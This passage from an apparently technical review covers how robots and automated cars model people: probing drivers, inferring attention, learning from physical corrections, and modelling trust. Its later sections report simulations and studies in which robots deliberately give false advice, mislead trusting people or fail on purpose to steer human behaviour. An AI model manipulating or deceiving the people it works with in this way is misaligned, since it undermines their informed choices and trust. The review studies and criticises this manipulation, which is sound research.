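The near misses show that a filter alone isn't enough. It can prevent a crash, but it acts only after the other driver has been frightened.

Other researchers limit the risk of the probe itself. Gadginmath and colleagues combine progress, safety and information in one weighted objective, and according to their project page, a risk threshold prevents dangerous probes. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) limits conditional value-at-risk, the average loss across the worst outcomes. With 100 simulated futures and a 5% tail, for example, the car averages the losses in the five worst futures. It does this for each way the driver might behave, such as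 yielding gradually or braking suddenly, and a probe must stay below the limit in every case. This is stricter than limiting the average risk, because a probe that is usually harmless can still fail.

A fixed limit doesn't take account of how much the car knows. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, linked the safety margin to the uncertainty about the driver:

- clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)
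- required margin = basic margin + κ × variance
- penalty for uncertainty ∝ 1 − clarity

The variance measures how uncertain the car is about the driver's characteristic, such as aggressiveness, and κ sets how much caution this uncertainty adds. With a basic margin of 1 metre and κ = 2, a variance of 1 requires a margin of 3 metres in the worst cases. If probing reduces the variance to 0.25, the required margin shrinks to 1.5 metres and the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The car therefore keeps a wider margin while it is uncertain about the driver, and loses its incentive to probe as that uncertainty falls.

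In 500 simulated merges, the planner succeeded 94.6% of the time and collided 1.2% of the time. An adapted version of the 2018 planner by Sadigh and colleagues succeeded in 86.6% and collided in 3.0%. The closest competitor collided in 1.4%, which is a difference of one collision. A further 2,880 simulations tested simpler versions of the new planner:

| Version | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Average time (s) |
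|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best guess about the driver as certain | 78.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

The adaptive margin makes probing considerably safer, which supports the basic idea. But the version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions and learned the least about the driver. The full planner saved more than two seconds per manoeuvre and succeeded more often, but its collision rate was slightly higher. Whether that trade-off is fair depends partly on the other driver, who shares the risk but may not save any time.

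The other drivers in this experiment were also simulated, and their characteristics stayed fixed. These limits on probing all concern physical danger. A probe can satisfy them and still annoy or intimidate someone, because none of the objectives accounts for how the person experiences it.

### Mistaking inattention for preference

The 2016 planner represents distraction as a lower weight on avoiding collisions, so it treats a driver who hasn't seen a car as one who doesn't much mind hitting it. The two drivers can behave alike in a single encounter but differently in others. A driver who cares little about collisions will pass close to everything, while one who has missed a single car may carefully avoid the others. Sounding a horn may alert the driver who missed the car, but it may make no difference to one who cares little about collisions.

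Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model inattention directly. In their model, a person plans with a simplified picture of the scene that contains only some of its objects. They then act as well as possible given that picture, as if everything they left out did not exist. The probability of each picture is

P(picture) ∝ exp(value of acting on it − number of objects in it + bias)

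The value is the reward the resulting plan would actually get in the full scene. Subtracting the number of objects represents the mental effort of keeping track of them. The bias is a weight for each type of object, multiplied by the number of objects of that type in the picture. A negative weight for ice, for instance, means the person tends to overlook it.

Suppose a plan that allows for an ice patch earns 97 points on average, and one that ignores it earns 95 because the car sometimes slips. Subtracting 1 point for including the ice leaves 96, against 95 for leaving it out, so an unbiased driver includes it 73% of the time. A bias of −3 lowers the score for including it to 93, and the driver then includes it only 12% of the time.

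Attention-aware inverse planning infers a driver's biases from the driver's actions. For each possible set of biases, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each picture the driver might have formed by the probability of the observed actions given that picture, then adds up the results. The best estimate is the set of biases that makes the actions most probable.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recorded 125 trips by each. The algorithm recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so even those with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars usually had to take them into account, and their behaviour revealed little about the bias. This limitation is awkward because engineers will often care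 most about whether drivers notice dangerous objects.

Banerjee and colleagues also applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. This method assumes that the driver sees everything, so it can explain driving over ice only as a preference or a mistake. The researchers supplied the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust how random and far-sighted it assumed the driver to be.

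The fit to the trips was still poor. The original driver crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this scene to show that the problem can occur, so it isn't evidence of how often reward inference would go wrong in ordinary traffic.

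For a more realistic test, they selected ten scenes of merging, yielding and lane changes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They simulated 215 drivers, each of whom noticed only one other vehicle per trip. The biases concerned how that vehicle was moving, such as whether it was heading towards the driver's car. The algorithm reliably recovered the biases from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

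The traffic was real, but the drivers under study were simulated. The study used the same model to generate and interpret their behaviour, so its success shows that the calculation works, not that people plan this way. The model also fixes what a driver is aware of at the start of each trip, so a simulated driver can't notice a cyclist halfway through.

Twelve minutes is far longer than most encounters between strangers at an intersection, so the method may suit a car learning its own driver's habits better than one deciding whether to merge. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed they knew what the driver valued. If a car has to learn a person's values and attention together, a failure to brake could be evidence about either.

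## Learning rules that allow for human error

A push on a robot can be ambiguous because part of it may be accidental. For example, someone who pulls a robot arm down so that it carries a cup of coffee closer to the table may also accidentally pull it towards their own body. If the robot treats the whole movement as deliberate, it will learn a preference that the person doesn't have.

Engineers can make such mistakes less likely by building a model of human error into the rule that updates the robot's estimate.

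### A correct push and an accidental one

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, developed a rule for robots that learn online, meaning during the task itself. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the right weights. The robot repeats four steps:

1. It plans the path with the highest total reward under its current weights.
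2. When someone pushes it, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the result as the path the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights.
4. It plans a new path and carries on.

The update in the third step is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

where α is the learning rate. If the push brings the path closer to the table, for example, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The rule is an approximation based on the noisily rational model, with an added cost for the person's effort.

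Suppose the robot has one weight for closeness to the table and another for closeness to the person. Both start at 0, the right values are 0.5 and 0, and α is 0.5. The error is the distance between the robot's weights and the right ones.

| | Change in features (table, person) | New weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | – | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Correct push | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.30 |
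| Accidental pull | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.57 |

After the accidental pull, the robot starts to bring the cup towards the person, who has to push it away again to undo the mistake.

Learning from pushes is still useful. In a test by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then returned to its original path.

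To reduce accidental learning, the researchers also tried updating only one weight at a time, for the feature that the push changed most. If a push changes the features by (0.4, 0.2), this rule ignores the smaller, probably accidental change. The rule makes things worse when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. After the accidental pull shown in the table, the weights would be (0, 0.4) and the error would be 0.64.

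In simulations, a clumsy person corrected the robot during 3.56 time steps on average with one-at-a-time learning, compared with 5.24 with the original rule. Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. One-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo their corrections. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, it also learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle closer to correct but learned the height less accurately. People pushed for about as long and as hard with either rule.

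### StROL

One-at-a-time learning relies on a fixed assumption about human error, that the largest change is the intended one. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, instead trained the learning rule on examples of the errors they expected. They treat the rule as a dynamical system, in which the robot's estimate moves from step to step according to an equation:

next θ = θ + α × g(x, u_H, u_R, θ)

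Here θ is the robot's estimate of the weights, x is the state, and u_H and u_R are the person's and the robot's actions. The function g gives the direction and size of the update. In the coffee example, g is the difference between the two paths' features. In traffic, u_H is another driver's steering and acceleration, so a car can learn from ordinary driving without anyone trying to teach it.

The estimate should settle at θ*, the person's true weights. With e = θ* − θ as the error, the squared error shrinks after an update if

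α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

The first term grows with the size of the update, and e · g measures how well the update points towards the right answer. An update can therefore fail by going in the wrong direction or by overshooting. For the correct push in the table, the left side is 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16, so the error shrinks. For the accidental pull, it is 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07, so the error grows. Mehta and colleagues derived this condition with Lyapunov analysis, a standard control engineering method for checking that a system settles. They call the set of human actions that satisfy the condition the basin of attraction.

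StROL, short for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, enlarges this set by adding a correction ĝ to the original rule:

new rule = g + ĝ

A neural network computes the correction. The designers train it before the robot meets anyone:

1. They sample a person's true weights from a prior, which describes the preferences people are likely to have.
2. They calculate the action that would best teach those weights and add random error to it. They can also add a consistent bias.
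3. They adjust the network to make the left side of the condition, with g + ĝ in place of g, as negative as possible in total across all the samples.

For the accidental pull, a correction of (0.2, −0.6) would change the update from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.2). The error would then fall to 0.32 instead of rising to 0.57. The network could learn this correction if most people in its training wanted the cup near the table and few wanted it near themselves. But the training minimises a total, so it doesn't guarantee that every sampled action will satisfy the condition.

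### How StROL performed

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with four alternatives in simulation:

- the original gradient rule, g
- one-at-a-time learning
- a rule that ignores actions that don't fit any of the robot's features
- a network trained from scratch, without g.

In the driving test, an automated car drove ahead of a human-driven one on a two-lane highway. The automated car had to infer whether the human driver wanted to change lanes and pass, or stay behind until it moved over. In the other test, simulated people pushed a robot arm during the first five time steps to show whether it should go to a cup or a plate. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot's path earns than the best possible path, with both scored by the person's true preferences.

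| Simulated people | Highway: error (250 drivers) | Robot arm: regret (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | StROL lower than all the alternatives | StROL lower than all the alternatives |
| Much noisier or more biased | Similar to most alternatives | StROL still lower |
| With unexpected preferences | Similar to most alternatives | Similar to the first three alternatives |

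A wrong expectation therefore removed StROL's advantage in some cases, but did not make it clearly worse than the simpler rules.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the robot when it used StROL than when it used one-at-a-time learning or the rule that ignores poorly fitting actions, and its final path had lower regret (p < 0.05 for both measures). They also found the robot more intuitive to teach with StROL.

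StROL was trained on preferences that matched two of the three tasks, and the other methods were not. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this prior, which roughly indicated what people would ask for. Mehta and colleagues report that StROL outperformed the alternatives even when it had no prior, provided that its model of human error was accurate.

With the two older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the robot performing badly. Giving up is a form of disuse, so this is a promising sign that a better human model can reduce undesirable adaptation. But the researchers did not report how often participants gave up.

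The prior can also work against people with unusual preferences. If the correction is too strong, they can't teach the robot a preference that its designers did not expect. Someone who can't reach far may want the cup close to them, and a robot trained on other people could keep treating their pulls as accidents. Mehta and colleagues limited this problem by capping the correction at the size of the original update, but they had to choose the balance between the two by hand.

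### People who misjudge risk

The simulated people in StROL's training made random errors around the best action. Real people also make systematic errors, especially when an outcome is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues, who ran the cup-stacking experiment, based their risk-aware model on cumulative prospect theory, a description of such errors from behavioural economics. It distorts both the rewards and the probabilities:

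- felt value of a gain = gain^a
- felt value of a loss = −k × loss^b
- felt probability = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), rescaled so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1

The exponents a, b and c are between 0 and 1. If k is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If c is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. The model multiplies each felt value by its felt probability and adds up the results. This total replaces the plain average in the noisily rational formula.

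In the traffic-light example, a driver returning a rental car approaches a yellow light while an automated car waits to turn left across the driver's path. If the driver keeps going and the light turns red, the driver gets a $500 ticket. If the driver stops, the rental car will be late, and the driver will be fined for that.

Suppose the late fine is $50 and the light has a 5% chance of turning red. Driving on then costs $25 on average. With β = 0.04 per dollar, the noisily rational model gives the driver a 27% chance of stopping. If c is 0.6 and the dollar values are left undistorted, the 5% chance feels like 15%, driving on feels like a $73 loss, and the chance of stopping rises to 71%. If the light has a 95% chance of turning red, both models predict that almost everyone will stop.

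Kwon and colleagues put this choice to 30 people online. They varied the chance of a red light, how much people knew about it and how long they had to decide. Most people chose to stop even when the chance was only 5% and driving on was the better choice on average.

The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from people's choices using the logarithm of the KL divergence, for which lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3. The difference came from the 5% case, as the models did about equally well at 95%. In an online version of the cup-stacking task with 50 people, the models scored −8.7 and −1.3, respectively.

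These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same choices. With only two options, the extra parameters let the risk-aware model match almost any split, which the noisily rational model can't do. The formula can describe these choices, but the scores don't measure how well it would predict a new driver's. The participants were also answering a survey and had no real fines to pay.

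The laboratory experiment is more convincing because the robot used the model to plan around real people. Participants worked faster with the risk-aware robot and rated it as more efficient, but their general preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

The risk-aware model probably helps only with close decisions. When one option at the traffic light was much better than the other on average, people chose it in 93% of trials, and the simpler model can predict those choices well. The risk-aware model also requires the robot to know the rewards and probabilities that a person faces. An automated car seldom knows how bad being late would be for another driver.

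### When the human model is wrong

A robot can also use such a model in reverse to infer what a driver values. Suppose the car sees someone stop at the light with the 5% risk. If the driver judges probabilities accurately, paying $50 to avoid that risk makes sense only if a ticket would cost them at least $1,000. If 5% feels like 15% to them, a ticket of about $340 is enough.

But some drivers may judge the probability correctly and really stand to lose $1,000, perhaps because a ticket would raise their insurance premiums. For them, the noisily rational model is more accurate, and the more sophisticated one underestimates how much they want to avoid a ticket.

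Simple models can fail badly too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they can see both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better.

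There is good reason to model people's biases, but only when engineers know which biases people have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person could choose from. In the most extreme case, the robot shifts its estimate towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors of this kind do less harm, so engineers may be able to err deliberately in the safer direction.

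Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses an imaginary person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot has recorded, which real people are unlikely to do.

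Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / m) × average KL divergence between person and model

The constant m describes how sharply the probability of an action changes with the weights. With m = 2 and a divergence of 0.04, the typical error is at most 0.2. Reducing the divergence to 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.1. The result requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a weight increases, it does not become more likely again with further increases. Hong and colleagues found that this condition seems natural for many kinds of behaviour, but they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

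A lower limit doesn't mean that every improvement in the model makes the estimate more accurate. Still, in simulations of short-sighted people and people who overestimated their control, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the estimated reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and gradually blended it into a model of a near-perfect player. The more closely the model resembled the human players, the more accurately it could infer where they were trying to land.

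This supports the case for better human models, but every step in the test moved the model closer to a known answer. Engineers who add a bias to their model without data on their users may make it less accurate.

### The mistakes people actually make

Recent experiments suggest that random error around the best action describes real corrections poorly. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 shapes into matching holes. Without help, the robot would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the others.

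People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and were more prone to give the competent one corrections it didn't need (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite. A robot that treats a lack of correction as approval would therefore learn that its mistakes were acceptable when it was performing worst. The results did support one common assumption, that more precise corrections take more physical effort.

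People also time their corrections differently from how many models assume. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, analysed how eight people supervised simulated robot arms. The supervisors usually stepped in after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained robot.

The researchers' learning method therefore treats corrections as suggestions. The robot gets a bonus for the actions a person corrected it with, which encourages it to try similar ones, and the bonus has less influence as people intervene less often. A separate estimate of long-term value excludes the bonus, because including it could lead the robot to value the mistakes that make people step in. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots. This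 is good evidence for treating corrections as imperfect, although only one person supervised the three main tasks on a real arm.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) assumes only that a person prefers the corrected movement to the one it replaced, not that the correction is the best possible. This is a weaker assumption than earlier methods make. The model can also assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in.

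Wang and Fitzgerald tested these assumptions on 876 corrections by 120 people. Comparisons with the corrected movement were particularly good for inferring the person's goal. Behaviour before the correction was better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about a second. The combined model worked about as well for people it had not been trained on. They have yet to test the model in a robot that learns online.

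People can also correct a robot without touching it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that StROL and similar methods learn only when someone moves the robot, so a robot using them learns nothing if a person moves the pitcher out of the way instead. The robot can also ask for guidance. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), it works out which preferences a person's teaching has left unclear, then asks the person to choose between possible movements.

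### Whether people change how they correct

None of these experiments tracked how people's corrections to a learning robot changed over repeated sessions. In the first experiment by Losey and colleagues, people attempted each task twice with each robot, and their performance did not differ significantly between attempts. In the StROL study, the robot retained nothing it had learned between trials. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded corrections at different stages of the robot's training, but mainly compared them with the robot's final behaviour rather than with the same person's earlier corrections.

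Wang and colleagues show that people respond to a robot's track record. However, their robot followed preset movements and only appeared to learn, so people's teaching could not improve its performance. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes a larger set of recordings made in the same way, with 3,585 corrections by 120 people. These could show how corrections change within an hour, but not how people adapt to a robot that learns from them.

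Some evidence suggests that people do change how they teach. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot only appeared to learn, yet people exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. This extra effort did not affect what the robot did later.

People working with a robot that really learns may start pushing harder if they find that it ignores part of each push. A learning rule trained on ordinary pushes could then wrongly treat the extra force as a sign of a stronger preference and overshoot, so people would have to push the robot back. Designers could include exaggerated pushes in the training, but they would first need to know how people's pushes change with practice.

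## Robots that model a person's trust

People also change how much they rely on a robot as they see how it performs. They may ignore good advice from a robot they have seen make two mistakes, or stop checking one they have seen succeed for a month. To plan for this, a robot needs a trust dynamics model, which describes how trust changes with experience, and a trust-behaviour model, which describes how people act at each level of trust.

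In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) found in simulation that whether a robot tries to earn or lose a person's trust can depend on how it models the effect of trust on that person's behaviour.

### Advice at 15 sites

In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first, estimates the chance of a threat and recommends whether to wear protective gear. The person then decides. Using the gear takes time, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat.

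The task reward subtracts the person's health loss and one fifth of the time lost:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −1 − 0.2 × 300 = −61 | −100 − 0.2 × 50 = −110 |
| No threat | −0.2 × 250 = −50 | −0.2 × 30 = −6 |

With these numbers, wearing gear is the better choice when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

The person's average trust in the robot is

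trust = α / (α + β)

where α represents good experiences with the robot and β bad ones. If the robot's advice matches what turns out to be at the site, α rises by 10. If it doesn't, β rises by 20, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do. (One equation in the paper swaps the two cases, but the description makes the intended rule clear.) Starting from α = 50 and β = 100, trust is 0.33, and one more site changes it to

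- 60 / 160 = 0.375 after a success
- 50 / 170 = 0.294 after a failure.

Trust becomes harder to change as experience builds up. When α = 500 and β = 1,000, a failure would lower trust only from 0.333 to 0.329.

This trust model comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which compared the model's predictions with people's own trust ratings. The model predicted most participants' trust accurately, but some people's ratings fluctuated much more than it allows, and others' stayed low whatever the robot did.

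### Ignoring advice or doing the opposite

Guo and colleagues compared two trust-behaviour models. In both, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. The models differ in what happens the rest of the time:

- In the disuse model, the person ignores the advice and decides from a less accurate threat report issued before the mission.
- In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

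The second model is based on psychological studies of how people treat each other, so it is unclear how often anyone responds to a robot this way.

Suppose trust is 0.33, the robot is certain that there is a threat, and the earlier report put the chance at 70%. The table gives the probability that the person wears gear and the expected task reward:

| Robot's advice | Reverse psychology | Disuse |
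|---|---|---|
| Wear gear | 33%, reward −94 | 80%, reward −71 |
| Go without | 67%, reward −77 | 47%, reward −87 |

With the disuse model, the robot does best by giving honest advice. With the reverse-psychology model, it earns about 16 points more by recommending the wrong thing, because the person will probably do the opposite.

The false advice also makes the next deception easier. The person finds a threat where the robot had recommended going without gear, so trust falls to 0.29 and the chance of doing the opposite of what the robot recommends rises to 71%. If trust fell to zero, the robot could control the person's choice completely by always recommending the wrong action. It would have the same control if the person trusted it completely. Its advice affects the person's choice unless trust is exactly 0.5.

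A reward-maximising robot therefore benefits from moving trust away from the middle, and failing moves it faster than succeeding. From α = 75 and β = 75, five failures lower trust to 0.30, so the person does the opposite of what the robot advises 70% of the time. Five successes raise trust only to 0.625, so the person follows the advice 62.5% of the time. In the simulation, the robot chose to mislead people even when trust was neutral or slightly above neutral.

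Guo and colleagues call this manipulation and warn that it could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. Their model leaves out this possibility because, although trust changes with experience, the rule that turns trust into behaviour is fixed. The simulated person therefore keeps reacting to the robot's advice however often it is wrong. A real person might work out that the robot is always wrong, or turn it off.

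### A reward for gaining trust

To discourage manipulation, the researchers added a bonus to the robot's reward:

- corrected reward = task reward + λ(k), if the robot's action gains trust
- corrected reward = task reward, otherwise

The size of the bonus depends on the site number, k:

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is 80 / 2.65 = 30.2 at site 1 and 80 / 1,809 = 0.04 at site 15. In the example where a threat is certain, honest advice at site 1 now earns −94 + 30 = −64, which is more than the −77 for false advice. At site 15 the bonus is too small to change the result, so false advice still earns more.

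The full simulation showed the same pattern. With several sites left, the corrected robot gave honest advice at most levels of trust, but near the end it went back to manipulating distrustful people. The bonus shrinks so that the robot concentrates on the task later in the mission. Shrinking it makes sense if the person and robot will never work together again, but not if they have another mission.

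Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of person, robot and reward. The table shows the averages for missions that paired an accurate robot with people whose trust started at 0.33. When the true chance of a threat is 50%, this robot's estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 29 for the earlier report.

| Robot assumes the person will | Robot's reward | Task reward if the person does the opposite | Task reward if the person ignores advice | Final trust |
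|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Do the opposite | Task and trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Ignore advice | Task only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Ignore advice | Task and trust | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

If the robot correctly assumes reverse psychology, the trust bonus raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowers the task reward from −768 to −833, because the robot stops exploiting the person's distrust. If the robot assumes reverse psychology but the person follows the disuse model, the bonus improves the task reward from −809 to −763, because the robot gives less false advice to someone who would not do the opposite.

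The bottom half of the table suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have the robot assume the disuse model. That robot ends with more trust than the corrected robot, and the bonus makes almost no difference to it. Going by these averages, it also gets the highest task reward unless more than about 47% of distrustful people do the opposite, in which case the manipulative robot does best. The corrected robot never has the highest expected task reward, so the case for the bonus depends on valuing trust or honesty for their own sake.

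The robot had less reason to mislead people who began with high trust, at 0.67. For them, the bonus changed the task reward by only 3 points if they did the opposite of what the robot advised, and improved it by 18 points if they ignored the advice.

The simulated people followed one of the two models exactly. The results show what a robot would do if it assumed one of these models, and how much worse it would perform if that model were wrong. They can't show which model describes real people better.

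### Taking advantage of trust

A robot can also mislead people who trust it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who don't know a robot's reward function and try to work it out from the robot's actions. A person trusts the robot if they assume that it acts only to achieve its goal, and not to influence their beliefs.

In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't carry at the same time. Each gets one point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying n plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2n² points and the person loses 0.25n².

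If the person knows these costs, the robot carries two plates in both rounds. It earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person earns 4 without carrying anything.

Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's cost. Carrying a second plate in the same round adds one point to the robot's reward and costs three times as much as carrying the first, so a straightforward robot would carry both if the first cost less than a third of a point. When the robot brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates in the second round. The robot then earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. By misleading the person, the robot gains 0.4 points, while the person loses 2.

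A person who allowed for the possibility of deception, and already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot, would not be fooled by this. In that version of the example, the robot carries all the plates.

Misleading a person can sometimes benefit them. In another simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way so that the person would expect little help, and both did better on their objectives than when the robot acted straightforwardly. But the trick could backfire when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions.

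Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, with a virtual robot that also applied forces. In five trials, the robot helped to keep the pole upright. In five others, it unbalanced the pole at the start to get the person to do more. People controlled the cart for more of the time when the robot unbalanced the pole than when it helped (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05).

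Participants also misjudged the disruptive robot's goal. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but agreement that the robot wanted to do this was 5.6 on a seven-point scale for the helpful robot and 3.5 for the disruptive one. Participants felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

Losey and Sadigh suggest that this kind of behaviour could help in rehabilitation, where patients benefit from doing more of the work themselves. It might also counter the tendency to leave everything to an assistance system. In the user study, the robot increased people's involvement this way, but they performed worse and misunderstood what the robot was for. A driver who misunderstood a lane-keeping system in the same way might switch it off. The robot in the study followed a simple rule inspired by the trust model, so the study didn't test the full planner.

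### Why maximum trust is not the best goal

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats trust as a hidden state that a robot infers from whether people let it work. In the paper's task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

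| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, people who trust the robot more think it is more likely to succeed, and they choose whether to let it try according to the noisily rational formula with β = 1. Someone who gives the robot a 70% chance with the glass expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6 points from letting it try, and does so 35% of the time. At a 90% chance, the expected reward is 1.8 points and the person lets it try 86% of the time. Failing with a bottle loses no points, so even someone who gives the robot a 70% chance lets it try 67% of the time.

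The researchers fitted the model to 222 people's responses to videos of the robot. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with the largest falls among people who had trusted it most. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. Someone who always steps in therefore gets no chance to learn that the robot is capable, which helps explain how disuse can persist.

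A robot planning with this model moved the bottles first to build trust, and left the glass until last. A second robot, which assumed people's behaviour did not depend on trust, went for the glass first. Both robots always succeeded. The trust-aware robot earned more reward in an online experiment with 201 people (p = 0.006) and with a real arm and 20 people (p = 0.004). With the real arm, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass, and never for the can.

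This is good evidence that modelling trust can reduce disuse, at least within one short task. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better because it postponed the risky objects until people had seen it succeed. Engineers could have written a rule to start with the safest objects, but the planner found this order without one.

Since the robot never failed, people could not trust it too much. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), so the person should step in. They also reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

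The robot that maximised performance reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it failed with the bottles on purpose, to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. A robot that maximised trust reached for the glass first, when the person was most likely to step in, which would prevent them from seeing it fail.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the performance-maximising robot averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it shows that more trust isn't always better for the team.

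Deliberately dropping bottles is a strange way to warn a person about the glass, however, because it makes them trust the robot less with bottles, which it can handle. The model has only one number for trust, so it can't represent a person who trusts the robot with one object and not another. The researchers considered an arm that could not speak, but a light that meant "please take this one" might have worked without the deception.

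### Later experiments with people

The human experiment closest to Guo and colleagues' simulation came a year later. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone and rated their trust in it after each house. The drone used the same kind of trust model and trust bonus as the simulation, and was programmed to assume that people would do the opposite of what it advised when they distrusted it.

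The trust model predicted people's ratings with a typical error of about 13 points on a 100-point scale. As in the 2020 study, some people's trust changed too quickly to predict well, and other people's trust stayed low. Everyone used the same drone, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus prevented manipulation. The paper also doesn't report how often people did the opposite of the advice because they distrusted the drone. It recommends trying other trust-behaviour models.

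Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced reverse psychology with a version of the disuse model. If a person doesn't follow the advice out of trust, they use the noisily rational formula to decide for themselves:

P(person does what the robot recommends) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(person would have chosen it anyway)

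If a person's trust in the robot is 0.4 and they have a 70% chance of making the same choice as the robot anyway, they agree with it 82% of the time. A robot that used this agreement rate as its measure of trust would greatly overestimate how much the person trusts it.

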